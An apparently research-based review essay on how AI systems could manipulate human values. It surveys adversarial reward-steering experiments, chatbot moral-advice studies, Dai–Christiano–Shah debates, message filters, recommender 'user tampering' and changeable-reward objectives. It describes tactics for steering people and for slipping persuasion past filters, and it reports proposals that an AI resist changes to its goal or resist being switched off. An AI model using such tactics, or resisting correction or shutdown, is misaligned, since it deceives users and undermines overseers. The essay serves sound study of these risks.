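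3. They recruited 157 new people to play against the finished adversary. The imitation player ran in the background and received each person's real choices, which gave the adversary a running estimate of what that person would do next.

People chose the target square 70% of the time, and the imitation player chose it 76.4% of the time. In simulations with the imitation player, the adversary rewarded the left square until the player had settled on it. The adversary then assigned rewards to the right square in rounds when the player was unlikely to choose it, so the player didn't see most of that square's rewards.

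A sensible person might well do the same, since the right-hand square seemed to give almost no rewards. The preference need not have lost people many rewards, because anyone who chose the same square throughout would have collected 25, whichever square it was. So the experiment is better evidence that controlling people's experience gives control over their choices than that their judgement is erratic. That control also depends on knowing the person being steered. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got the model that imitated people to choose the target square only 58.1% of the time.

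In the second task, which had 350 rounds, people were meant to press the space bar for a common shape but not for a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and didn't observe the player. It placed more of the rare shapes near the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. The 139 people who saw this order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

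The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person receives 20 units and decides how many to give to a trustee. The experimenter triples the gift, and the trustee decides how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible as the trustee. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. They trained a second adversary to make the two players' earnings as equal as possible, and it left a smaller gap than either the random trustee or the first adversary. The second adversary is more relevant to well-meaning AI, because it also steered people, but towards a result that many of them would probably accept.

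*Attractor Inversion* (2026) models the first two kinds of task with a network of four units, small enough for researchers to inspect. According to its analysis, the adversary not only influences individual choices but also reverses the preference that the simulated player settles into when rewards stop. If the same is true of people, an auditor trying to detect such steering would have to examine the whole schedule of rewards, because each reward could look normal on its own. The paper proposes a method for doing this.

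### Moral advice from chatbots

In December 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*) asked ChatGPT in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers then had 1,851 US residents each read one of these answers, labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or a moral advisor, before giving their own judgement on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one.

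The effect was strongest in a version where the only way to save five people is to push a stranger off a bridge. Most people normally reject this, but a majority approved of it after reading advice in favour. Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice. But participants' guesses about how they would have judged without it also leaned towards the advice they had read.

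In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) repeated the bridge case in May 2023 and analysed 1,269 people's answers. Some participants received ChatGPT's recommendation with its reasons, and others received only the recommendation. The table shows the share of people in each experiment who thought it right to push the stranger.

| Experiment and source of advice | After advice to push | After advice not to push |
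|---|---|---|
| 2022, ChatGPT, with reasons | 63% | 25% |
| 2022, moral advisor, with reasons | 72% | 17% |
| 2023, ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| 2023, ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| 2023, moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| 2023, moral advisor, without reasons | 78% | 19% |

Dai had worried about extremely persuasive wrong arguments, but here giving reasons made no measurable difference to how well advice worked. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people in a painful dilemma welcome any advice that gets them out of it, and find their reasons afterwards. An AI could mislead someone in that state without a persuasive argument, and checking arguments carefully may not protect the user.

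The gaps in the table overstate how far advice moved anyone from their own view, because every participant received advice in one direction or the other. The 2022 experiment also counted only the 767 people who could later identify both the advice and its source, and they may have taken the advice more seriously than the rest. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with 1,925 people and likewise found that ChatGPT's advice influenced them about as much as an expert's. But decisions based on negative emotions were harder to shift, and advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect.

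ChatGPT later stopped taking sides on the trolley problem, but chatbots' moral advice can still be inconsistent. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that language models' answers to moral questions were highly sensitive even to relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the case of the man and his brother's rent, because participants had a conversation and the researchers checked on them two weeks later. The researchers asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate, on a nine-point scale, the immorality of events such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants discussed four events with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot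 that avoided moral questions. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below.

Ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation, and were at 6.8 two weeks later. Among the 26 people with ratings it tried to raise, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of the other four events hardly changed. The paper describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the change in that time wasn't statistically significant. Even a steady effect would be striking, because political persuasion by chatbots loses more than half its effect within a month.

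Chance may explain part of this result. Someone who rates an event 8 today will tend to rate it slightly lower next time even without a chatbot, because extreme ratings are partly accidental. The chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they would drift anyway, and this drift wouldn't fade after two weeks. The control events don't rule this out, because their ratings averaged about 5.5, so high ratings drifting down and low ones drifting up would roughly cancel. Teng and colleagues report that a supplementary analysis excludes this explanation. Randomly choosing which way the chatbot pushed would have been a stronger safeguard.

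It is also uncertain whether anyone's values changed. Participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers didn't shift consistently. A chatbot could lower a rating by suggesting an innocent explanation for the promotion, without changing what the person thinks about nepotism.

### The missing experiment on values

In the experiments on photographs and rewards, a program searched for inputs, and the search worked best when the program had a good model of people. But these experiments measured only how people judged pictures and played simple games for small sums. The moral experiments came closer to measuring values, but nobody in them searched for the most effective input. Krügel and colleagues showed people ready-made answers, and Teng and colleagues gave a chatbot instructions. Dai is concerned about an AI that combines the two by searching through many possible inputs and finding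 the one that changes what a person values.

*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (2025), a study without AI, suggests one way this could happen. Participants worked through 13 moral dilemmas and saw an outcome after each choice. The researchers arranged for some participants to see good outcomes when they weighed costs and benefits, and for others to see good outcomes when they followed moral rules. This influenced which approach participants relied on. An AI that controlled which consequences its user saw, much as Dezfouli's adversary controlled rewards, might influence how the user makes moral decisions without making any argument.

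The missing experiment would start with a question people care about, such as what they owe a dependent brother. Researchers would ask it twice, some weeks apart, to measure how much answers vary on their own. They would then train a model on how people respond to many arguments and stories, and use it to search for those that most change people's minds in a direction chosen by coin toss. A comparison group would get unoptimised arguments. Both groups would then spend several weeks away from the AI, hear the best opposing arguments and learn how the researchers had chosen the material. Finally, they would answer the question again and make a decision with real money at stake.

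If Dai is right, the optimised arguments should change people's views more, especially on unfamiliar questions such as whether it is wrong to delete a copy of a mind. If people return almost entirely to their original views after reflection, Shah's confidence in careful reasoning would seem justified, though the man in the rent case could still do damage before he reconsidered.

The coin toss helps with the hardest problem, which is that nobody knows the right answer. If the two groups, pushed in opposite directions, still disagree after reflection and each endorses its new view, then reflection has failed to undo the influence in at least one of them. Researchers can conclude this without deciding which group is right. That result would also mean the experiment had changed participants' values in a way that a full explanation could not reverse, so an ethics committee would have good reason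 to allow it only on questions where a lasting mistake would do little harm.

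## Answers proposed between 2018 and 2021

Dai, Christiano and Shah discussed remedies years before anyone tested whether a chatbot can change a person's moral judgements. Dai proposed an AI whose final goal depends on people living where nobody can corrupt them. Christiano proposed that AIs compete on people's behalf, so that competition doesn't distort how people decide what they want. He also described personal AI filters that would check a message before its recipient reads it.

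### An AI that answers to idealised people

Dai's 2018 proposal relies on the idea that a safer environment can make the same person safer. His example of an idealised human is a whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation detailed enough to reproduce how a particular person thinks. The emulation would live in a familiar virtual environment with other people for company. It would not face strange situations before it was ready, and powerful outsiders could not reach it with misleading arguments.

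An AI could have the final goal of doing what a group of such people would want once they had thought everything through and their views had settled. But simulating them would take far more computing power than an early AI is likely to have. Dai proposed telling the AI that, for now, it can serve this goal by learning from actual people, for example by imitating them or inferring their values. The AI would rely on what it learned from them only because it is usually a good guide to what the group would want, and would no longer need it once it could work that out directly.

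Suppose the man who paid his brother's rent has an AI of this kind. He accepts the bad argument and tells the AI to stop the payments. The AI treats this as evidence of what an idealised version of him would want, and since it has little other evidence, it may obey. Later it becomes powerful enough to work out directly what that idealised version would want, and it finds that he should have kept paying. An AI whose final goal was to do whatever he currently wanted would have had no reason to reconsider.

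Shah summarised the proposal as an AI that ignores real people's values once they start to contradict one another. Dai replied that this might be too late, because everyone could be corrupted in the same direction and still agree. Dai thought the AI should work out the idealised answer as soon as it can. Until then, it should assume that the people around it might become corrupt at any time without its noticing, and resist any attempt to change its final goal.

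So the man could still correct his AI about the amount of the rent, but he couldn't rewrite it to serve his present opinions. This is a serious weakness because the designers may have described the idealised people badly, and the AI would resist someone trying to repair that mistake just as it would resist someone corrupt. One reader of the proposal expected the idealised people to be somewhat inaccurate predictions of real ones in practice. They might stay sane for only an hour at a time, and would be safer only because of where they lived. The reader hoped they could build better models of people, so that early errors wouldn't affect the final result.

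Shah preferred to train the people who supervise AIs not to have these weaknesses. The AIs could then learn from these supervisors to ask whether humanity is ready for a new technology before handing it over. Dai asked whether so much power would corrupt the supervisors. Shah agreed it might, but wasn't sure this ruled out the idea.

They also disagreed about whether sheltered people judge well. Shah cited a blog post about the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who reportedly considered waterboarding an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners until he underwent it himself, though he must already have known it was unpleasant. Shah thought people in the middle of a situation might judge it better than people reasoning about it from somewhere comfortable. He added that ordinary life would itself be a distributional shift for anyone who had lived only in a safe simulation.

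Christiano and Dai answered that idealised people could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their judgement and, unlike real people, could wait until they were ready for it. Shah withdrew the objection, though he noted that an idealised person might refuse to be waterboarded even if the experience was important for making the right decision. Christiano mentioned two other ways the setting could distort idealised people's judgement. They might work out that they were in a simulation and behave differently, or put their own interests ahead of those of the real people they stood in for.

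Nobody has emulated a human brain, so this design remains untested. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues, in which an adversary steered a much simpler model that imitated human players somewhat more reliably than it steered real people. A model of people can therefore be easier to steer than the people themselves, even in a game with two options. An AI that relied on a model's moral judgement would need a far better model than this.

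### An AI that can do philosophy

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai imagines a machine that solves very important problems nobody can solve any other way. Its owners would try to find out how it works and make copies. If they couldn't, they would put layers of protection around it. Human philosophy is like this machine, and two ways to protect it are to keep idealised people in a safe simulation or to agree worldwide to stop technological progress.

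Dai also wanted someone to try the other option, finding out how the machine works. This would mean studying metaphilosophy, which asks what philosophy is and how it makes progress. If people understood this well enough to write it as an algorithm, they could give it to an AI. The AI could then tell a good argument from one that is merely persuasive. In the rent case, it would notice the step that doesn't follow. It could also work out what is good even if its designers didn't know.

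Shah was pessimistic because people had thought about what is good for thousands of years without much agreement. Dai replied that this was a tiny fraction of the thinking that could be done in the universe. He added that few people had studied how philosophy is done, which he considered a different and possibly easier question.

Shah then asked why people couldn't build a corrigible AI first and solve metaphilosophy with its help. Dai thought this was circular, because metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so an AI that is bad at philosophy wouldn't help much. Shah expected AIs to have roughly the same mixture of strengths as people, and pointed out that they could learn from a lot of philosophical writing. Dai answered that there is far more scientific writing, and that science also has experiments, which expose mistakes in a way nothing in philosophy does. Developers might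 also neglect philosophical skill because customers pay more for technical skill.

Dai granted that AIs might become good at philosophy for the same unknown reasons that people did. He thought relying on this was risky, since nobody would know whether such an AI was improving people's views or leading them astray. Shah agreed that this was a strong argument.

Another possibility is that no way of doing philosophy is correct, and people just follow methods they got from their upbringing and surroundings. The AI would then have nothing to discover. But one reader argued that this would make the work more urgent, because people would have to decide which methods they endorse before handing the questions to something smarter than themselves.

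The problem of checking an AI's philosophy was still open several years later. In *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview by the research organisation Forethought, Dai discusses whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs on questions about the long-run future. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one participant suggests testing AIs on philosophical cases where people are already confident of the answer. Another considers this an improvement but also wants to examine the AIs' basic standards of reasoning, because a list of right answers doesn't settle how people should decide which answers are right.

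A test on cases where people agree could still expose an AI that reasons badly. For example, Oh and Demberg found in 2025 that merely relabelling the options changed language models' moral answers, which anyone can recognise as a failure without a theory of ethics. But passing such tests wouldn't show that an AI can be trusted on the questions Dai is mainly worried about, where people disagree or have no view.

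### Leaving competition to AIs

In 2021, Christiano described aligned AI as a step towards decoupling deliberation from competition. Deliberation includes thinking, learning from other people and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. It pushes people towards whatever beliefs and habits help them win. He feared that AI would speed up competition so much that people would end up with values they had never really chosen.

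He explained the idea with two rivals, Alice and Bob. They could stop competing until they have worked out what they want, but they would have to halt both fighting and any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later. Or they could compete now and deliberate afterwards, but years of rivalry would change them both.

With aligned AI, they could have a third option. Each has an AI that earns money, fights if necessary and keeps its owner safe. The AIs gather what Christiano calls flexible influence, meaning resources such as wealth and security that are useful for almost any goal. Meanwhile, Alice and Bob take their time deciding what they want, and then tell their AIs how to use those resources. If the AIs shield them well enough, the conclusions Alice and Bob each reach do not depend on who is winning. Christiano imagined this lasting ten years or even a generation,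 though he later conceded that so long a period might not be realistic.

Alice can safely wait only if her AI can compete on equal terms with AIs that already have fixed goals. Christiano examined this condition in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. For example, if an unaligned AI would get rich by building chip factories, Alice's AI can build them too. Under this assumption, if people with aligned AIs start with 99% of the world's resources, they should be able to keep about 99% of the influence.

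The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. Christiano's version has no comparable proof, and he offered it as an assumption that people might use in an argument or try to make true.

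Dai objected that an AI that respects its owner's mistakes will lose to one that has no owner. If the owner, Alice, cares too little about the distant future or can't follow a subtle plan, her AI may pass up strategies that an unaligned AI would use. Christiano replied that Alice would ask for something closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than to "start a car company", and her AI would use everything it knew about acquiring influence.

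Dai answered that Christiano's earlier writing had described AIs with much narrower tasks, such as scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected the argument assumed narrow wishes to show that the AI would be safe and broad ones to show that it would be competitive. Christiano said he had always meant what people would prefer on reflection, including what they would on reflection count as being in control. Dai took this to mean that an AI could resist Alice's attempt to switch it off if it believed she would, on reflection, want it to keep running. If he was right, Alice would have a more competitive AI but lose some of the protection that corrigibility normally provides.

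The assumption could also fail because some goals are easier to compete for. AIs may be easier to train for goals whose achievement is easy to check, and groups may find it easier to coordinate around simple goals. Someone who cares little about destruction can also profit from threatening it, while someone who cares more can't copy that strategy without risking what they value. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a later talk that even after people have solved alignment, good values might lose a long competition to "locust-like" value systems that pursue growth and power for their own sake. Dai had argued in 2018 that people with simple values would be harder to manipulate, and Carlsmith's concern is that such values may also be better at gathering resources.

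### Conversation belongs to both

Alice can leave the factories to her AI, but she needs to have some conversations herself. Bob knows things that she doesn't, and hearing a good argument from someone who believes it is part of how she works out what she thinks. However, Bob may want to win her over, which brings the competition they had delegated to their AIs back into their deliberation. He can leave out inconvenient facts, mislead her or play on her fears. He also has a reason to become smarter as fast as possible so that he can manipulate her better, even if he has to rely on an AI he doesn't fully trust.

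They could deliberate apart for a long time, but then they couldn't learn from each other, and when they met again, neither would know whether the other had turned hostile. They could also agree at the start not to manipulate each other, if they could define manipulation. Dai said that in a sane civilisation, many people would already be studying how to define it and how to enforce such agreements. Christiano admitted he had no clean answer and didn't expect a complete separation to be possible.

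One reader pointed out that Alice's AI may also need to interrupt her. As competition creates stranger situations, the AI will face choices where it can't tell what she wants, and she may not know either. She then has to deliberate at the speed of the competition, which the arrangement was meant to prevent.

News of who is winning can also affect deliberation. While neither side knows who will end up more powerful, both have reason to agree to treat each other with respect. Once one side is clearly ahead, it has less to gain from such an agreement. Christiano suggested that the two sides could avoid learning the result until they had reached a settlement. He worried less about this problem than about persuasion.

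Nobody has tested whether people reason better when AIs compete on their behalf. But the persuasion experiments up to 2026 support Christiano's doubts about completely separating reasoning from competition. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI arguing for a position can shift people's political opinions in one short conversation. If Bob's AI can talk to Alice, it can compete to influence her views as well as for money.

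### Whether competition keeps deliberation sound

Even a complete separation might do harm. Christiano imagined a community that reasons so badly it gets basic facts wrong and reaches insane conclusions about how to use its wealth. Normally, better-informed rivals would overtake it. But if its AI protects its share of the world's resources, the community can go on making the same mistakes forever.

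Christiano saw this as a safeguard that people would lose, but Dai suspected that competition may be the reason people deliberate as well as they do. He argued that today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely by conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or raise living standards. Without such pressure, standards might drift at random. People express beliefs partly to show loyalty or intelligence, so beliefs can change like fashions in clothes. New technologies such as social media can also unintentionally damage a society's habits of reasoning. And if people think and argue largely to gain status and allies, it isn't clear why they would keep doing it well once AIs secured those things for them.

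Christiano saw little evidence that societies get permanently worse at reasoning. In many cases where they had regressed badly, he thought violence or insecure property had played an essential part, and his proposal was meant to protect people from both. Dai accepted that he had no direct evidence of permanent decline, since nobody can observe the far future. He pointed instead to decline he saw around him in 2021, such as people close to him who were certain that the 2020 US election had been stolen and whom he couldn't persuade otherwise.

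Dai's history shows at most that competition spread good standards, not that they would disappear without it. It also supports his case better for factual beliefs than for values. An army with a false theory of gunpowder loses battles. But the man who stopped paying his brother's rent has more money than before, and misjudging what he owed will not make him fall behind his rivals. Competition may even favour people who make this kind of moral mistake.

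Christiano hoped to keep some of the benefit through harmless forms of competition, such as states trying to be good places to live. He worried more that people would use AI to lock in a poor view before they had a chance to reconsider it, and he leaned towards restricting some kinds of binding commitment. He and Dai also estimated how much value might be lost through bad deliberation, and Dai's estimate was much higher.

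### Filters that read messages first

If Alice can't avoid talking to people who may want to manipulate her, her AI could at least filter what they send. Christiano described such filters in the comments on *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), his fictional account of a future in which society handles AI fairly competently but things still go badly. Dai had asked how people in the story avoid manipulative messages without cutting themselves off from everyone outside a small trusted circle.

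Christiano expected several protections to work together. People would ignore most messages from strangers. Automated systems would read a message first and report its intended effect, so the recipient could decide whether to read it and how to respond. Senders would often have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harm, so manipulation would cost them money even if it was detected late or only some of the time. He compared the problem to computer security and thought it might be too hard for civilisation to cope with, though not especially hard in principle.

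Dai had argued in 2018 that manipulation is easier than defence against it. Christiano answered that the two need similar skill. If a charity's AI can predict that a certain letter will make a donor give for reasons he would reject on reflection, an equally capable AI working for the donor can predict it too.

He supported this with a simple model. The donor's AI aims to act on the judgement the donor would reach after ideal deliberation. It can't observe that judgement, so it uses his actual conclusions as evidence. Suppose that half of the charities that write to him deserve his money by that ideal judgement. After reading plain letters, he approves of 80% of the deserving charities and 20% of the others, so a charity he approves of has an 80% chance of deserving the money. Now suppose a fundraising AI writes letters that win his approval for 95% of the deserving charities and 90% of the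 others. If his own AI takes these figures into account, his approval raises its estimate that a charity is deserving only from 50% to about 51%.

Dai replied by describing a different kind of attack, in which someone tells an AI to talk to Christiano under the person's own name, for years if necessary, until he adopts some moral theory and spreads it to his friends. The AI imitates an ordinary conversation about ethics and avoids anything a filter might flag. Dai asked what the filter could report about such a message that wouldn't also apply to one from a sincere friend.

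He considered a filter that learns what the friend would naturally say and flags anything unusual. But people sometimes change their minds unexpectedly. If Dai reached a surprising moral conclusion, his own AI might warn him that Christiano's filter would flag it. People would then share the ideas that filters wouldn't flag, and moral progress would depend more on the filters than on anyone's thinking. If the filters were badly designed, people might be unable to fix them together, because an offer to improve someone's filter could itself be an attack.

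Christiano preferred to examine a message's effect, whoever sent it. An attacker's AI might, for example, generate several things that a person could naturally say and send the one that pushes Christiano furthest towards a particular theory. He thought that a filter would detect after a few messages that the errors kept pushing in the same direction.

A rough calculation shows when this works. Suppose honest remarks push his opinion by random amounts with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who always sends the most effective of ten remarks pushes it by an average of about 1.54, or 15.4 after ten messages. Ten honest remarks would usually add up to something within about 6 of zero, so a total of 15.4 is good reason for suspicion. But if the theory is true and the best arguments support it, an honest friend's remarks might also average 1.54. The filter could not distinguish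 the two totals, and it has no access to the remarks that the attacker decided not to send.

Christiano recognised this gap but thought it arises only when the right answer depends on things that other people know and the recipient and his AI don't. He also wanted people to put off difficult moral questions until the most dangerous period was over, and to have their AIs disregard untrusted messages as evidence about what is good until then. His main worry about this plan was that people would keep arguing on the internet anyway.

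So a filter can predict how a message will change its reader's mind without defining manipulation, but it can't determine whether the change is a mistake unless it has some standard for good judgement. The donor's AI needs to estimate how often the letter would persuade him to give to charities that don't deserve his money, which it can partly do by checking how the charities used past donations. A moral theory has no similar record, and for such questions the filter needs much of the understanding that Dai hoped to get from metaphilosophy.

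Shah suggested a filter that needs less of this understanding. The filter could warn the reader that a letter is one-sided, or that a different letter would have convinced him of the opposite, and ask whether he still wants to read it. Dai replied that a capable AI could probably find a persuasive counterargument to anything, so the warning would always appear. The counterarguments might also mislead the reader, and friends might stop sending him ideas for fear that his AI would talk him into the opposite view.

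Christiano argued that a defender with the adversary's model of people could make the same predictions as the adversary, and a defender could have done so in the reward game of Dezfouli and colleagues. But a filter would need to examine long sequences of messages as well as single ones, just as an auditor of that game would need to examine long sequences of rewards. Counting manipulative cues isn't enough either, because Akbulut and colleagues found that such cues didn't reliably indicate how much people's views changed.

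The defender also has to be as capable as the attacker. Researchers who study debate between AI systems rely on a similar condition. They expect an AI to be unable to hide a flaw from a similar AI that can see its reasoning or the information it works from, but a much stronger AI might be able to. A donor's filter would usually not see the reasoning of the charity's AI, and a large organisation can probably afford a better model than the donor can.

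## Models of an AI that changes the person it serves, 2020 to 2026

Christiano's message filter would have to predict how a message will change its reader. An AI that can predict this could also use the prediction to change the reader in whatever way improves the AI's own score. From 2020, researchers built mathematical models of this possibility, beginning with recommender systems, which choose the articles, posts or videos people see.

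### Users who are easier to predict

A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning more about its users or by making them more predictable. For example, a news site that publishes inflammatory articles may drive away moderate readers and keep those whose clicks are easy to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs.

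One apparent safeguard is to build a recommender that optimizes only for the next click, because the benefit of changing a user usually comes later. Krueger and colleagues tested this idea with a small game in which a program either cooperates or defects each round. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating earns a full point more in the next one. A program that optimizes only for the current round should therefore defect, and programs trained with simple methods almost always did.

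The result changed when the researchers added a second layer of training, which ran many copies of the program and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Large populations then often learned to cooperate. Copies that had happened to cooperate earlier were likely to have higher scores at selection, so cooperation could spread even though no copy planned ahead. A company that builds a short-sighted recommender and keeps whichever version performs best could therefore end up with one that gets lower scores at first by changing its users in ways that raise its scores later.

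In a simulated news recommender, this selection also produced more accurate predictions and larger changes in readers' interests. Those interests would have changed even without it, because Krueger and colleagues assumed that seeing an article always makes a reader more interested in its topic. The simulation shows how a training method can exploit readers whose interests change, but it doesn't measure how much real readers' interests change. A remedy that moved programs between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, worked in the small game but not in the news recommender.

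### A simulation of user tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies recommenders trained to maximise clicks over a long period. It uses the term user tampering for cases where a recommender manipulates a user's opinions to increase later engagement. Under the paper's definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training wouldn't have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on what users like. Researchers can therefore identify tampering without deciding whether a program has intentions.

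Their simulation works as follows:

1. In each session, the recommender offers one user 30 political articles, one at a time. Each comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and the recommender earns a point for every click.
2. There are five simulated users. The strongly left-wing user, for example, initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. The centrist clicks on 40% of centrist articles and 20% of the others.
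3. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, his chance of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a limit of 75%. Right-wing users respond to left-wing articles in the same way. Centrists don't change.
4. The recommender sees only how many articles it has offered from each source and how many the user has clicked on. It learns by trial and error which choices lead to the most clicks over the whole session.

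The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of a session finding out which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, although the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it showed articles from the user's own side, which he was now more likely to click on. It used the same strategy on users who weren't in its training, but not on the centrist, whose opinions it couldn't change.

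A simple calculation shows why this produces more clicks. Suppose the factor is always 1.1. If the strongly left-wing user sees only left-wing articles, he clicks on 12 on average. If he sees seven right-wing articles first, he clicks on only 0.7 of them on average, but his chance of clicking on a left-wing article rises to the 75% limit. He then clicks on about 17 of the 23 left-wing articles that follow, for a total of about 18 clicks.

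The result depends on the assumption that opposing articles make people more partisan. If they made people more moderate, the strategy would lose clicks. Even a small increase in partisanship is enough, since one right-wing article at the start makes up for the clicks it loses if it raises the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by slightly more than one percentage point. But the model also assumes that the effect never fades and that nobody leaves after seeing a series of articles they dislike. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the effect on research that found increased polarisation among people who saw opposing views on social media, and they call their version greatly simplified.

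When Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training, the recommender consistently learned to polarise users, though it didn't need to tamper with them to score well. A simpler recommender, which chose at random for the first ten articles and then kept to whichever source had done best, earned about as many clicks.

### What it costs to leave users alone

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to measure unwanted changes in users' preferences and train a recommender to avoid causing them. In their simulation, users gradually adopt tastes they expect the recommender to satisfy. Some tastes make a user's choices less random, so a recommender can get more engagement by steering users towards those tastes.

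The researchers scored each recommender against three sets of preferences: those users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations. A higher score means the recommended items suited those preferences better.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Original preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
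| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for changing users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scores best on engagement and worst on both of the other measures. The penalised recommender does much better on those two, partly because its training rewarded it for those scores. Carroll and colleagues describe its loss of engagement as slight, but its engagement is almost 30% lower than that of the unpenalised long-term recommender. A company that earns money from engagement might not accept that loss.

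A real company would also have to predict how its users will change, because it can't observe their preferences directly. The researchers trained a model to do this from simulated users' past choices. The model correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but underestimated the unpenalised one's harm.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which manipulating users would raise the system's score. All three studies share this limitation. Many real recommenders meet one of the main assumptions, because they are scored on how users respond after earlier recommendations have influenced them. It is less certain that the change that raises the score most is harmful, or that a recommender can find it among everything else that affects people's tastes. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence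 happens in practice.

### Preferences that an action can alter

The studies of recommenders treat some changes as suspicious, but people also change for the better. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked what an AI should aim for if its actions can alter the preferences by which people judge it. Their model has five parts:

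- **States**, written s, describe the outside world.
- **Cognitive states**, written θ, include a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- **Actions**, written a, are the things the AI can do.
- **A transition rule** gives the probability of the next s and θ, given the present s and θ and the AI's action.
- **Reward functions**, written R_θ, give the score that a person in cognitive state θ would assign to an action and its result.

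The usual model of an AI agent has one reward function, and the AI tries to maximise the sum of its scores over time. In the new model, a person can score the same action differently after she changes, so the instruction to maximise her total score is incomplete until someone specifies which θ to use at each step.

Suppose an AI chooses a woman's news for ten days. It can give her the careful reports she already likes, which score 1 a day and leave her preferences unchanged. Or it can show her gossip on the first day, which scores 0 but gives her a taste for angry commentary, and then show her angry commentary for the other nine. Each of those nine days scores 2 by her new preferences and −1 by her original ones.

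If the AI uses the preferences she has on each day, the totals are:

- Leave her unchanged: 10 × 1 = 10
- Change her: 0 + 9 × 2 = 18

If it uses her original preferences throughout, the totals are:

- Leave her unchanged: 10 × 1 = 10
- Change her: 0 + 9 × (−1) = −9

An AI whose only goal is to serve her could choose either course, depending on whether it serves her as she is now or as she will become.

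### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for such an AI. The table applies them to the news example, assuming that without the AI she would keep her original preferences and read the same careful reports.

| Objective | How the AI judges a course of action | What it does to the reader | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By her preferences on each day | Changes her | Rewards undesirable influence |
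| Final reward | By the preferences she ends up with | Changes her | Rewards influence even more strongly |
| Initial reward | By the preferences she started with | Leaves her unchanged | Can lock in her old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences she would have had without the AI | Leaves her unchanged | Gives no credit for helping her improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | By her preferences on each day, but they must develop as they would have without the AI | Leaves her unchanged | Often permits little except doing nothing |
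| Myopic reward | By the score of the next step only | Leaves her unchanged | Makes the AI less capable and can still reward influence |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Somebody has to decide what is correct |
| ParetoUD | It must be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences she could have, and no other such course may be better by one set without being worse by another | Leaves her unchanged | Often permits only doing nothing |

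Existing systems are trained on objectives that resemble the ones that reward an AI for influencing people. Recommenders that maximise long-term engagement come closest to real-time reward, because they count clicks as they happen. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, and by then it may have flattered or misled them.

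Judging by a person's original preferences can also go badly wrong, although it seems safer. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, although he would hate the life. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him to become a poet and then keeps him writing, however unhappy he is. The AI therefore changes his preferences even though its objective ignores the new ones.

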